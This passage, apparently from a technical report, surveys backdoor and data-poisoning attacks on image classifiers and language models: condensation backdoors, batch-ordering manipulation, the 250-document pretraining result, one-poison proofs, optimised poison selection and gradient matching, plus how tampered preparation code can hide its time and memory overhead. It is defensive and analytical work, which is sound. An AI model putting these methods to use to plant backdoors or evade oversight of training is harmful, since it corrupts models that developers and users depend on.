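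The program starts with pictures made of random pixels and trains a model on them. It measures the model's error on the real pictures, changes the synthetic pixels to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. A developer who can't store or process the full dataset may pay someone else to condense it, or buy a condensed set without seeing the original. Liu and colleagues consider what a dishonest supplier could do if it controlled the condensation but had no influence over how the customer trains.

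Adding a trigger to the finished condensed set doesn't work well. When Liu and colleagues poisoned one of the 100 pictures, the attack success rate was only 15.2%, and a customer can easily look through 100 pictures. They therefore poisoned the real pictures before condensing them, stamping a white patch of 2 by 2 pixels on 1% of them and changing the labels. They tested this on four datasets, with two kinds of network and two condensation methods. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the success rate stayed below 14%, close to the figure for a clean model, because condensation discards most of the information in the originals, usually including the patch.

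The stronger attack, DoorPing, changes the patch during condensation. In each round, the program adjusts the patch so that the current model reacts to it more strongly, stamps the new version on 1% of the real pictures, and continues condensing. This raised the success rate above 95% in 14 of the 16 combinations; in the other two it was 81.1% and 69.3%. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 64.9% for a set condensed without the attack.

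A customer may use a different network from the one the supplier used. Whether the backdoor still works on it depends mostly on the condensation method. One of the two methods adjusts the synthetic pictures until their gradients resemble those of the real data. With this method, every DoorPing backdoor condensed on a small network called ConvNet worked on two other networks with 100% success. With the original method, most backdoors did not work reliably on other networks, but clean accuracy also often dropped close to guessing, so even a set without a backdoor would have been of little use to that customer.

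Having only 100 pictures to inspect is a limited advantage, because they are synthetic and have no originals to compare them with. Liu and colleagues also report that nobody could recognise the trigger in them. They tried nine published defences against DoorPing and concluded that the attack can get around them, but in their own results one defence, STRIP, worked in most cases. STRIP overlays other pictures on each input to the finished model and looks for answers that never change, which suggests that a trigger is overriding everything else. It caught nearly all the triggered pictures in 13 of the 16 combinations and about 89% in another, but missed all of them in the remaining two, both on a dataset of clothing pictures.

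The attacker can respond with an earlier, weaker version of the patch, which the finished model still recognises. In Liu and colleagues' example, STRIP then let through about 60% of the triggered pictures, and the attack success rate fell to about 77%. That makes STRIP worth running, as long as the customer doesn't treat the absence of warnings as proof that the model is clean.

*SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) made the trigger itself harder to see. The attack first trains a surrogate model on a condensed set with no backdoor and finds the two classes the model confuses most often. It then trains a generator to add a faint pattern, different for each picture, that pushes pictures from one of those classes towards the other. The attacker relabels some of these altered pictures, mixes them with real pictures of the target class, and condenses that class again.

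Yang and colleagues tested this on five datasets with four condensation methods, using 50 synthetic pictures per class. The success rate was at least 97.3% in all 20 combinations. DoorPing did as well or better in many of them but failed badly in others, with a success rate of only 16.5% on CIFAR-10 under one of the newer methods. They measured how visible the trigger is with a similarity score, where 1 means the triggered picture is identical to the original. Their image-specific patterns scored 0.66, compared with 0.08 for a fixed pattern.

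The attacker has to accept whichever pair of classes is easiest to confuse. Yang and colleagues say the attack may be less effective if the attacker wants a particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack also needs a relatively high poisoning rate, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider but a small one for a supplier who controls the whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues also tested two defences that can suppress the backdoor, but neither offered a good trade-off between suppression and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 13.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 13.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The best result was on STL-10, which also has ten classes, where the same defence reduced the attack's success rate from 97.3% to 4.3% and clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.2%.

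A customer who owns the original data can have it condensed again by someone unconnected with the supplier, or at least train a model on a sample of it and see whether that model and one trained on the supplier's condensed set disagree on particular kinds of picture. A customer who bought only the condensed set can do neither, and has to rely on the supplier's records. Yang and colleagues recommend reproducible condensation and strict tracking of how each set was made. Condensation also reduces accuracy enough that a developer who is able to train on the real data has a good reason to do so apart from security.

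### Ordering

The last step before training is to shuffle the examples and divide them into batches. Nearly all neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch. A single batch may be unrepresentative, but if the batches are random, their gradients match the gradient of the whole dataset on average. An attacker who controls the order can make the batches non-random without changing any example.

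Training a model on the same examples in a different order can produce a different result, even if the model has only one weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and there are two training examples. Example A fits best when the weight is 1, example B fits best when it is 0, and each update moves the weight halfway to the best value for the current example. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If B comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5.

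The general rule has the same form. In 2021, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, wrote out the result of one epoch as a sum. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, then:

final weights = starting weights − η × (sum of all the batches' gradients at the start) + η² × (sum over all pairs of batches) + smaller terms

The order of the batches affects only the second sum, in which each pair contributes the gradient of the earlier batch multiplied by the curvature of the later one. Curvature here is how quickly a batch's gradient changes as the weights move. In the example with one weight, η is 0.5 and the first sum moves the weight to 0.5. The second sum contributes −0.25 if A comes first and nothing if B does, which gives the two results above.

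The attacker needs control over some component that handles the data before it reaches the model, such as the sampling code, the file system or the storage manager. In Shumailov and colleagues' attack, the attacker can't see the victim's model, so they train a surrogate on the same batches and use its losses to rank the examples. The researchers first used this method to lower the model's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, reordering whole batches cut test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and regrouping the examples into different batches cut it to between 26% and 31%. On AG News, where a small text classifier sorts news articles by topic, reordering whole batches had almost no effect, but regrouping the articles cut accuracy from about 91% to between 57% and 89%.

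Any developer who measures accuracy will notice damage as large as that seen on CIFAR-10. A backdoor has to be more precise, and Shumailov and colleagues used more than reordering to plant one. Their method is an earlier form of the one in the AugMix attack. It computes the gradient of a poisoned batch that the victim will never train on, draws 300 random batches of clean pictures, and delivers the one with the most similar gradient. The pictures and labels are all real, but some pictures appear more often than they should and others may not appear at all. The researchers call this batch replacement in their list of methods, although they describe the data as "only reordered" in their table of results.

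The table below gives CIFAR-10 results for a model first trained normally for ten epochs. One trigger is a flag-like pattern over the picture, and the other is a set of nine white lines. The ranges cover three batch sizes.

| Attack | Triggered pictures given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 10–11% |
| Ordinary poisoning with triggers in the data | Over 99% |
| Flag trigger, attacker can see the model | 69–91% |
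| Flag trigger, attacker uses a surrogate | 49–68% |
| White lines, attacker can see the model | 22–34% |
| White lines, attacker uses a surrogate | 16–18% |

Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an honestly trained model throughout. The best attack result, 91%, had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across target classes, and the spread was even wider for the flag trigger with a surrogate. Both triggers also altered 30% of the picture, which makes them hard to hide when the attacker uses them. The experiment shows that clean examples can teach a model a backdoor, but an attacker who could put poisoned pictures in the data would get far more reliable results.

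A year later, Rance and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, built the AugMix attack as an improvement on this one. Blend proportions can vary continuously, so the attacker can adjust them step by step to match a poisoned gradient, which works better than picking the best of 300 random batches. The AugMix attack reached 95.77% using only a surrogate model, while the ordering attack reached at most 91% and needed access to the model itself to do so.

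There is less evidence for language models. Shumailov and colleagues say that similar backdoor attacks work on language tasks, but all the backdoor results in the main part of their paper are for CIFAR-10, and their news classifier was tiny compared with modern language models. They also argue that the attack should become more effective on larger datasets, because the attacker has more batches to choose from. If they are right, the risk to large training runs could be greater than small experiments indicate.

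Batch replacement is easy to expose if the training program logs the identity of every example it receives, because an auditor can then count how often each one appears. In an untampered epoch without oversampling, each example appears exactly once. The counts are harder to interpret when a pipeline deliberately repeats rare examples, as the face-counting code described earlier does. Pure reordering does not change the counts, so the auditor also needs the seed of the shuffle to work out the expected order of the batches. Shumailov and colleagues likewise recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. The training program itself has to produce the log, because the attacker may control the sampling code or the storage system.

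| Step | What the attacker changes | What remains on disk | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | The pixels that the scaler will read | Pictures that look ordinary at full size, often with false labels | Someone who views the pictures at the model's input size or compares two scalers |
| Augmentation with rotation or blur as the trigger | The labels of the transformed pictures | A clean dataset and altered code | A code reviewer; someone who views augmented pictures with their labels; a tester who tries rotated or blurred pictures |
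| Augmentation with a generator | The generator's weights | A clean dataset and normal code | Someone who views the generator's output; a tester who sees clean accuracy fall |
| Augmentation with AugMix | The proportions of each blend | A clean dataset and altered code | A code reviewer; someone who times the code or checks the random numbers against a seed |
| Condensation | The synthetic pictures, before delivery | A small synthetic set with no recognisable trigger | An owner of the original data who has it condensed again; in many cases, someone who screens inputs to the finished model |
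| Ordering | Which real examples go into which batch | A clean dataset and altered sampling or storage software | Someone who logs each batch inside the training program and checks the log against the seed |

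## Estimating how many poisoned examples and how much computation an attack needs

An attacker who controls the preparation code can make as many poisoned examples as they like, but one who can only contribute data has to get each example into the training set. For the second attacker, it matters how many examples the attack needs and whether computation beforehand would reduce that number or make the examples harder to notice. A defender can roughly estimate both.

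### How many documents a language model needs

Earlier work on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of general text, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the required share stayed fixed, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

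Davies, Gal and their co-authors at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays almost the same as models and their training data grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

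The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model with no safety training will continue a harmful text anyway. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

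The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text for every poisoned document, but this made almost no difference to the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

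The figure of 250 is specific to this behaviour and this way of scattering the documents. In other tests, Davies and Gal's team trained a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But when the team packed more of them into each batch, the attack needed more in total. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. When whole batches were poisoned, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,100 examples. If an outsider's documents end up scattered through a web crawl, they are already spread across batches, so the attack needs fewer of them.

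### The count in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to make a pretrained model follow instructions. Davies and Gal's team poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, so that they would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. In a separate test on GPT-3.5-turbo with the language-switching backdoor, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

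The team fitted a formula to these last results. If n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples, then:

success rate = (2 / n) ^ (0.9 ^ p)

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The formula is less useful for predicting the total needed. With its rounded coefficients, it gives 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. The researchers also warn that many other formulas would fit the same range of data.

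The victim's training settings can matter more than the size of the dataset. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The timing of the poisoned examples also matters. When they all came at the beginning of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

### What the 250-document result leaves open

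The researchers put their poisoned documents directly into the training data. An attacker on the open web has to post more than 250 documents, because most of them will never reach the model, and quality filters are designed to remove text such as long runs of random tokens.

The study also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, whose backdoor came from fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. This test favours the defender because the examples directly correct the backdoor's behaviour, and a defender who didn't know that behaviour couldn't write them.

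Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Davies and Gal cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish backdoors survived but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, though Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after pretraining.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mentions backdoors that make a model leak sensitive data, but the study tested nothing that elaborate. It is not known whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. For planning, 250 documents is a reasonable figure for a crude backdoor in pretraining. Only one behaviour failed with 100 documents, so that number may not always be harmless.

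### When one example is enough

A single poisoned example is enough to backdoor some simple models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves this for an attacker who has never seen the training data. Earlier proofs required either many poisoned examples or full knowledge of the clean ones.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. Each example is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It puts the example in class +1 if the score is zero or more, and in class −1 otherwise. The attacker adds one very long example to the training data, labelled +1, that points in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, a random arrow is nearly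 perpendicular to every clean example. The clean data therefore contain little information about how the classifier should treat that direction, and the poisoned example can determine how it does.

The length it needs follows from a short calculation. Let r be the length of the poisoned example, R the length of the longest clean one, n the number of examples, and C the setting that decides how heavily training counts errors. Let τ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between the poisoned example and any clean one, where 0 means perpendicular. As long as the poisoned example scores less than 1, it pulls the weights towards itself and adds C × r² to its own score. The clean examples can take away at most C × n × τ × R × r. The poisoned example wins if:

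C × r² − C × n × τ × R × r > 1

Solving for r gives the condition in the theorem:

r > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, each made of 3,072 numbers as in CIFAR-10, and that R and C are both 1. A random direction will then almost certainly keep every cosine below 0.1. With τ at 0.1, the poisoned example has to be just over 100 times as long as the longest clean picture, or 200 times as long if there are 2,000 pictures. The attack needs only one poisoned example, but that example's length makes it extremely easy to find.

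The attack needs much less if the attacker knows a direction that is unused in the clean data, such as a pixel that is always black. Then τ is 0, and a length just over 1 is enough. The poisoned classifier also gives the same answers on clean inputs as one trained without the poison, so testing its accuracy on those inputs can't reveal the backdoor.

The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of the poisoned example to an input. Besides R, n and C, they need to know the learning algorithm and the largest score the model gives. To attack linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, they must also be able to query the trained model.

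The theorem extends to neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, but under stricter conditions that modern language models don't meet. The network must have no bias terms (constants added at each layer), its layers must be very wide, and its weights must stay close to their random starting values during training. Halving the error allowed in one step of the proof multiplies the required width by 16. The attacker must also know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned example.

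In experiments, poisoned examples worked even when they were shorter than the proof requires. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and small networks on seven datasets. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example was enough to make the model classify every triggered test input as the attacker wanted. On CIFAR-10, with the classes reduced to vehicles and animals, the poisoned example was at most as long as the longest clean picture. But the trigger was about four times that length, which is probably too large for the range of pixel values in an ordinary image file.

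The paper states that it doesn't study stealth. An example of normal length can still look nothing like a normal picture, and one in a random direction looks like noise. The paper suggests that some random directions might pass as normal in text and video, but it doesn't test this.

### Spending computation to choose better pictures

Most attackers choose at random which examples to poison, although some examples are much more effective at planting a backdoor than others. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Xia and colleagues proposed using a surrogate model to find the effective ones. The attacker trains the surrogate on a dataset that includes candidate poisoned pictures and checks after each epoch whether it gives the attacker's chosen answer for each candidate. A candidate's forgetting score is the number of times the surrogate gave that answer after one epoch but not after the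 next. The attacker keeps the candidates with high scores, replaces the rest with new ones chosen at random, and repeats the process.

*Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that selecting poisoned examples by forgetting score requires 25 to 50% fewer of them than selecting at random, for a similar success rate. The method is slow because each of its ten rounds is a complete training run. On CIFAR-10, the ten rounds take 300 epochs, ten times as many as the victim uses to train the final model.

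Wu and colleagues replaced the count with a measurement that takes six epochs per round, or 60 in all. They measure the distance between the surrogate's output for a poisoned picture and the output the attacker wants. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker wants the third, so the target output is (0, 0, 1). If the surrogate gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the distance is √(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81), or about 1.16. If it gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the distance is about 0.24. The attacker keeps the first picture, because the model has more to learn from it.

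On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues tried poisoning rates from about 0.06% to 0.14%, which is 30 to 70 of the 50,000 training pictures. The new score, which takes less computation, gave results similar to the older one's at the higher rates and better results at the lowest. It also did better than random choice when the surrogate's training settings differed from the victim's. At the lowest rate in that test, attacks using the chosen pictures succeeded 91 to 95% of the time, depending on the settings, compared with 86% for attacks using random ones.

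More computation made the new method worse. When the researchers trained the surrogate for more than 15 epochs per round, the chosen pictures worked less well than random ones, because the surrogate had already learned the most useful poisoned pictures and they no longer stood out.

All of these attacks stamped a coloured patch on the pictures and changed their labels. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied how to choose pictures for a clean-label attack. Their attacker supplies only one class of a dataset, such as a plant species that grows in one region, and can't see the other classes. This attacker can't use the forgetting score, which requires training a surrogate on the full data. Instead, the attacker runs their own pictures through a publicly available pretrained model and chooses the ones least like the others in their class. As Turner and colleagues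 found, pictures that are hard to recognise make a model rely more on the trigger.

This takes one pass through an existing model and no training. The scores correlate only moderately with those from a surrogate trained on all the classes (0.50 for one CIFAR-10 class). The attacker loses some precision but needs far less data and computation.

### Choosing examples for a language model

Which examples an attacker poisons can matter even more when there are only a few of them. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with three different backdoors, which made the model refuse harmless requests, answer with a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests. Within each test, they kept the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only which examples they poisoned. Across the three backdoors, success ranged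 from 3% to 80%.

Estimating how much each example helps and taking the best few often fails because the examples affect one another. In the refusal test, a search that added the best remaining example at each step had 0% success with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example had 0% success.

Muhamed and colleagues therefore score whole sets. They fine-tune the model on a few hundred random sets, then train a small text model on the results to predict how well a set will work. This predictor ranks 500,000 candidate sets, which takes little computation. They fine-tune on a few of the most promising sets, add the results to the predictor's training data, and repeat.

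The table compares the method with random choice when both had 1,500 fine-tuning runs. These tests used two to five poisoned examples and 100 or 200 clean ones.

| Backdoor | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Set found with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Destructive command | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Harmful compliance | 28% | 52% | 67% |

The results in the middle column require no clever method. Anyone who has enough computation to test 1,500 random sets and keep the best one gets a far better result than the average that most studies report.

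Each run took about three minutes on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), so 1,500 runs take about 75 hours. Muhamed and colleagues report about 76 GPU-hours for one benchmark. They separately estimate that 500 to 3,000 runs cost roughly $75 to $150. Those runs would take about 25 to 150 hours, which implies a price of $1 to $3 an hour, so a defender should recalculate with current prices.

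Larger runs, with up to nine poisoned examples and about 1,000 clean ones, took 40 minutes each, so 1,500 would take 1,000 hours. The researchers avoided most of this by training the predictor on the small runs and using only about ten large ones for the final choice, which added less than seven hours. In the larger refusal test, the chosen set succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 20% for random sets. In the compliance test it succeeded 58% of the time, only two percentage points more than the best method that needed less computation.

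The method also works when the attacker can't see inside the model. With 200 runs on a commercial fine-tuning service, the researchers found two examples that gave 72% success on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs.

The attacker needs a realistic copy of the victim's set-up, because every run includes the clean data. Sets chosen for Llama-3-8B did better than random ones on six of nine other models for the refusal and compliance backdoors, but on only four of nine for the command backdoor. The researchers did not try the method on pretraining, where each test of a set would require a pretraining run and almost no attacker could carry out the hundreds needed.

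One of their results seems to contradict the near-constant count. When they doubled the clean data and kept the same poisoned examples, success fell to 0%, but only when each training step used the whole dataset at once. Doubling the dataset then halves the weight of each poisoned example. In ordinary training on small batches, a poisoned example's weight within its batch doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and some of the attacks still succeeded up to 71% of the time. Developers train large models in small batches, so they shouldn't expect extra clean data to protect them.

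### Examples that never contain the trigger

All the attacks so far put the trigger itself in the training data, where a search might find it, but gradient matching does not. The attacks on augmentation and ordering in the previous section used the same principle to blend or select clean pictures. Here the attacker alters the examples before contributing them and needs no access to the victim's code.

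The attacker first trains a surrogate model and computes the gradient that would train it to give the wrong answer when the trigger is present. The attacker then changes ordinary, correctly labelled examples, within a limit that keeps them looking normal, until their gradient points in nearly the same direction.

To illustrate the matching, suppose a model has two weights, the triggered examples would produce the gradient (3, 4), and an unaltered picture produces (4, −3). The cosine between them is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0, so training on the picture does not help the model learn the trigger. If the attacker's changes turn the picture's gradient into (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and training on the picture moves the weights in almost the same direction as training on the triggered examples would.

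*Sleeper Agent* (2022) applies gradient matching to image classifiers and also selects which pictures to alter. It retrains the surrogate model while crafting the alterations, because a gradient that matches on one version of the model may no longer match after the model has trained on the altered pictures.

This retraining can easily take more computation than the matching. An attacker who adjusts 500 pictures over 250 rounds performs 125,000 gradient calculations, as many as in 2.5 epochs on a dataset of 50,000. Each takes longer than an ordinary one because the program must also work out how the gradient changes with the pixels. Retraining the surrogate four times at 30 epochs each would add 120 epochs. The total would fall between Wu and colleagues' 60 epochs and the 300 for the forgetting score, which is practical for small pictures. If the target is a large language model, the attacker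 may be unable to train even one surrogate of similar size.

In *Winter Soldier* (2025, later accepted at ICLR 2026), Bouaziz and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Davies and Gal describe the method as using gradients to optimise training text so that a model learns particular responses to particular prompts that never appear in its training data. A defender who searches the data for the prompt will therefore find nothing, and filtering alone can't rule out a backdoor. The altered text may still be conspicuous, because tokens can only be swapped for other tokens, not changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, which makes it harder to keep the text looking natural.

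### When computation buys stealth

The table brings these attacks together. The offline costs come from different models and datasets, so they indicate scale and are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Offline cost | What the attacker must know | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor in pretraining | About 250 documents | Almost none | How to get text into the data | A repeated phrase followed by nonsense |
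| One-poison attack | 1 | Almost none | Range and size of the data; training settings | Noise, often far outside the normal range |
| Forgetting score | 25–50% fewer than random choice | 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 | The full training set | Patches and wrong labels |
| Wu and colleagues' score | As few or fewer | 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 | The full training set | Patches and wrong labels |
| Choice with a pretrained model | Fewer than random clean-label choice | One pass through the model | One class of the data | A trigger on correctly labelled pictures |
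| Muhamed and colleagues' predictor | 2 to 9 in the Llama tests | About 76 GPU-hours for a small benchmark | The clean data; a way to fine-tune the model | A repeated phrase with the same odd answer |
| Gradient matching | Depends on how well the surrogate matches | Training and retraining a surrogate, plus the matching | Enough about the victim's model and data to build a surrogate | Slightly altered pictures, or odd text; no trigger |

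Using computation to choose the poisoned examples gives the largest reduction in the number needed when the attacker has barely enough. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately tested this case by using the smallest number that gave any real success. An attacker who can easily place twice as many may have no reason to use 76 GPU-hours on the choice. An attacker who must post on hundreds of pages for each document that gets through has a much better reason, but that happens mostly in pretraining, where this kind of search takes too much computation.

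Using fewer poisoned pictures helps an attacker hide from someone who checks only a sample. If an inspector looks at a random 1% of a dataset, the chance of seeing at least one of 70 poisoned pictures is about 50%. If the forgetting score cut the number to 35, the largest reduction it would give, the chance would be about 30%. But a mislabelled picture with a yellow patch looks just as suspicious if the attacker used 300 epochs of training to choose it.

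The same is true of Muhamed and colleagues' examples. In the refusal test, every poisoned example pairs a harmless request containing the same date phrase with the same short refusal. Someone could read all 909 examples in a day, and a search for repeated answers would take seconds. The researchers optimised only for success and did not test whether their sets could evade a defence. They suggest that an attacker could penalise sets that a filter flags, which would use some of the computation for stealth and probably make the attack less successful.

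Gradient matching and the altered bird pictures of Turner and colleagues use computation to keep the trigger or a wrong label out of what an inspector sees. Both depend on a surrogate or generator that resembles what the victim will use. A defender can make that harder with little effort by keeping the model design, training settings and exact mix of data private. This would not help against the 250 gibberish documents, because that attacker doesn't need to know any of those things.

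## Weighing running time against memory when tampering happens during preparation

An attacker who chooses examples on their own machines leaves no sign of that work on the victim's machines, but tampered preparation code adds runtime overhead that the victim can measure. The attacker can often reduce the extra running time by using more memory or storage, or use less of them by accepting a longer running time. This choice affects which of the victim's monitors might detect the tampering.

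Computer scientists call this a time-space tradeoff. Suppose a program often needs the sine of a whole number of degrees. It can calculate the answer each time, which needs almost no memory. It can also look the answer up in a table of all 360 values, which is faster but takes 2,880 bytes at 8 bytes per value. Because the values from 0 to 90 degrees recur at larger angles, sometimes with a minus sign, the program could store only those 91 values in 728 bytes, but each lookup would then need a little extra calculation.

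### Storing, generating or scoring examples

An attacker who tampers with preparation code has similar options. The code can carry a set of examples altered in advance and insert them into the batches, or it can alter the victim's own examples as it prepares them. It can also run a model on every batch to find the examples most worth altering, a kind of selection that attackers otherwise do offline.

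The figures below are arithmetic for an imaginary pipeline, not measurements. The attacker wants 1,200 altered images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three bytes per pixel:

224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes per image

1,200 × 150,528 = 180,633,600 bytes, or about 181 MB

Reading these images from storage takes very little time. Whether anyone notices the 181 MB depends on where the attacker puts it. ImageNet's 1.3 million training photos would take about 193 GB in the same uncompressed form, so an extra 181 MB would add less than 0.1%. It would be much more conspicuous in a software update to a small augmentation library. The code could instead download the images when it runs, but a network monitor might record the transfer.

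If the trigger is a fixed patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the code can store the patch in 768 bytes and copy it onto the chosen images. This uses hardly any time or memory, so the attacker has no real tradeoff to make. The tradeoff matters when each altered example takes a lot of computation to produce, as with gradient matching, which adjusts each image over many rounds. The attacker then has to either make the images beforehand and store them or slow down the victim's run considerably.

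Scoring adds running time instead. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, an ordinary training step takes as long as three forward passes. One extra forward pass through a scoring model of the same size increases that by a third, so a 30-hour run would take 40 hours. The scoring model also needs memory, about 40 MB if it has 10 million weights of 4 bytes each, plus working space.

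The attacker can avoid most of the delay by scoring each example only once, during the first of 90 epochs, and then reusing the list of chosen examples. This cuts the extra time from a third of the run to about 0.4%. Storing the positions of the 1,200 chosen examples takes 4.8 KB at 4 bytes each. The list may go out of date if the scoring model keeps learning, but not if the model is pretrained and fixed, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used to choose pictures for their clean-label attack.

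| What the code does | Extra memory or storage | Extra time | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts 1,200 stored images | 181 MB | Almost none | Someone who checks file sizes, downloads or the preparation program's memory use |
| Stamps a fixed patch | 768 bytes | Almost none | Nobody watching resource use; someone who views the prepared batches |
| Scores every batch | About 40 MB, plus working space | About 33% | Someone who times training steps or watches the graphics processor |
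| Scores once and keeps a list | The same during the first epoch, then 4.8 KB | About 0.4% of the run | Someone who compares the first epoch with later ones |

The 33% figure assumes that scoring and training compete for the same graphics processor. Preparation code usually runs on CPUs, which prepare the next batch while the graphics processor trains on the current one. Suppose training takes 300 milliseconds per batch and preparation takes 200. Tampered code can then add up to 100 milliseconds to the preparation of every batch without lengthening the run. To detect this delay, a developer has to time the preparation code separately, which could show an increase of up to 50%.

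### Measured overhead, and the problem of a baseline

In its basic form, the tampered loss code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built in 2020 adds one forward pass and two backward passes to each training step. By the rule of thumb above, these add 5 units to a step that normally takes 3, so an attacked step would take about 2.7 times as long. The code also uses more memory, because each forward pass stores intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

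The code needs the extra passes because the attacker can't see how training is going. It has to train the model on its ordinary task and the backdoor at the same time, and the right weight for each isn't known in advance. It therefore computes a separate gradient for each task and uses the two to set the weights.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how much this helps on a model that reads two-digit handwritten numbers. One trigger made the model add the two digits, and another made it multiply them. With the automatic balance, the model read 96.0% of ordinary numbers correctly, compared with 94.5% when the code gave every task the same fixed weight. The backdoors also worked slightly better. (The paper's text says that ordinary accuracy improved by at least 3%, but its table shows about 1.6 percentage points.)

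The automatic balance also did better than mixing any fixed share of poisoned examples into the batches. Preparation code without access to the model can only use mixing. Mixing avoids the extra passes because the victim's normal training step processes the poisoned examples with the rest, but it may plant a complicated backdoor less well. The difference is probably small for a simple patch that always produces the same label.

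The code can reduce the overhead by reusing the balance it has already worked out, which limits the extra work to one forward pass. It can also wait until the model has nearly finished learning. In the ImageNet attack with a pixel pattern, it ran only in the last 30 of 90 epochs, after the second scheduled cut in the learning rate. By the same arithmetic, the basic attack would then lengthen the run by about 56% instead of 167%.

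A third method is to attack only some of the batches. In a test on the film-review classifier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked 10% of the batches and replaced half of the examples in each with poisoned ones, so the model lost about 5% of its clean examples. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was between 90.4% and 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack.

Someone who doesn't know how much time and memory an honest run should take on the same set-up might not notice even the basic attack. If the attack uses so much memory that the program crashes, the user may assume that their batches were too large, since oversized batches often crash honest runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that time and memory use can reveal an attack only on models with known, stable baselines for a variety of training configurations.

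This argument is convincing for a researcher who downloads a library and tries it with different settings, but much less so for a company that retrains the same model every night with the same machines, batch size and software versions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention daily model updates as a reason for fine-tuning. A company that retrains this often has a baseline in its own records and doesn't need one for every configuration other people use.

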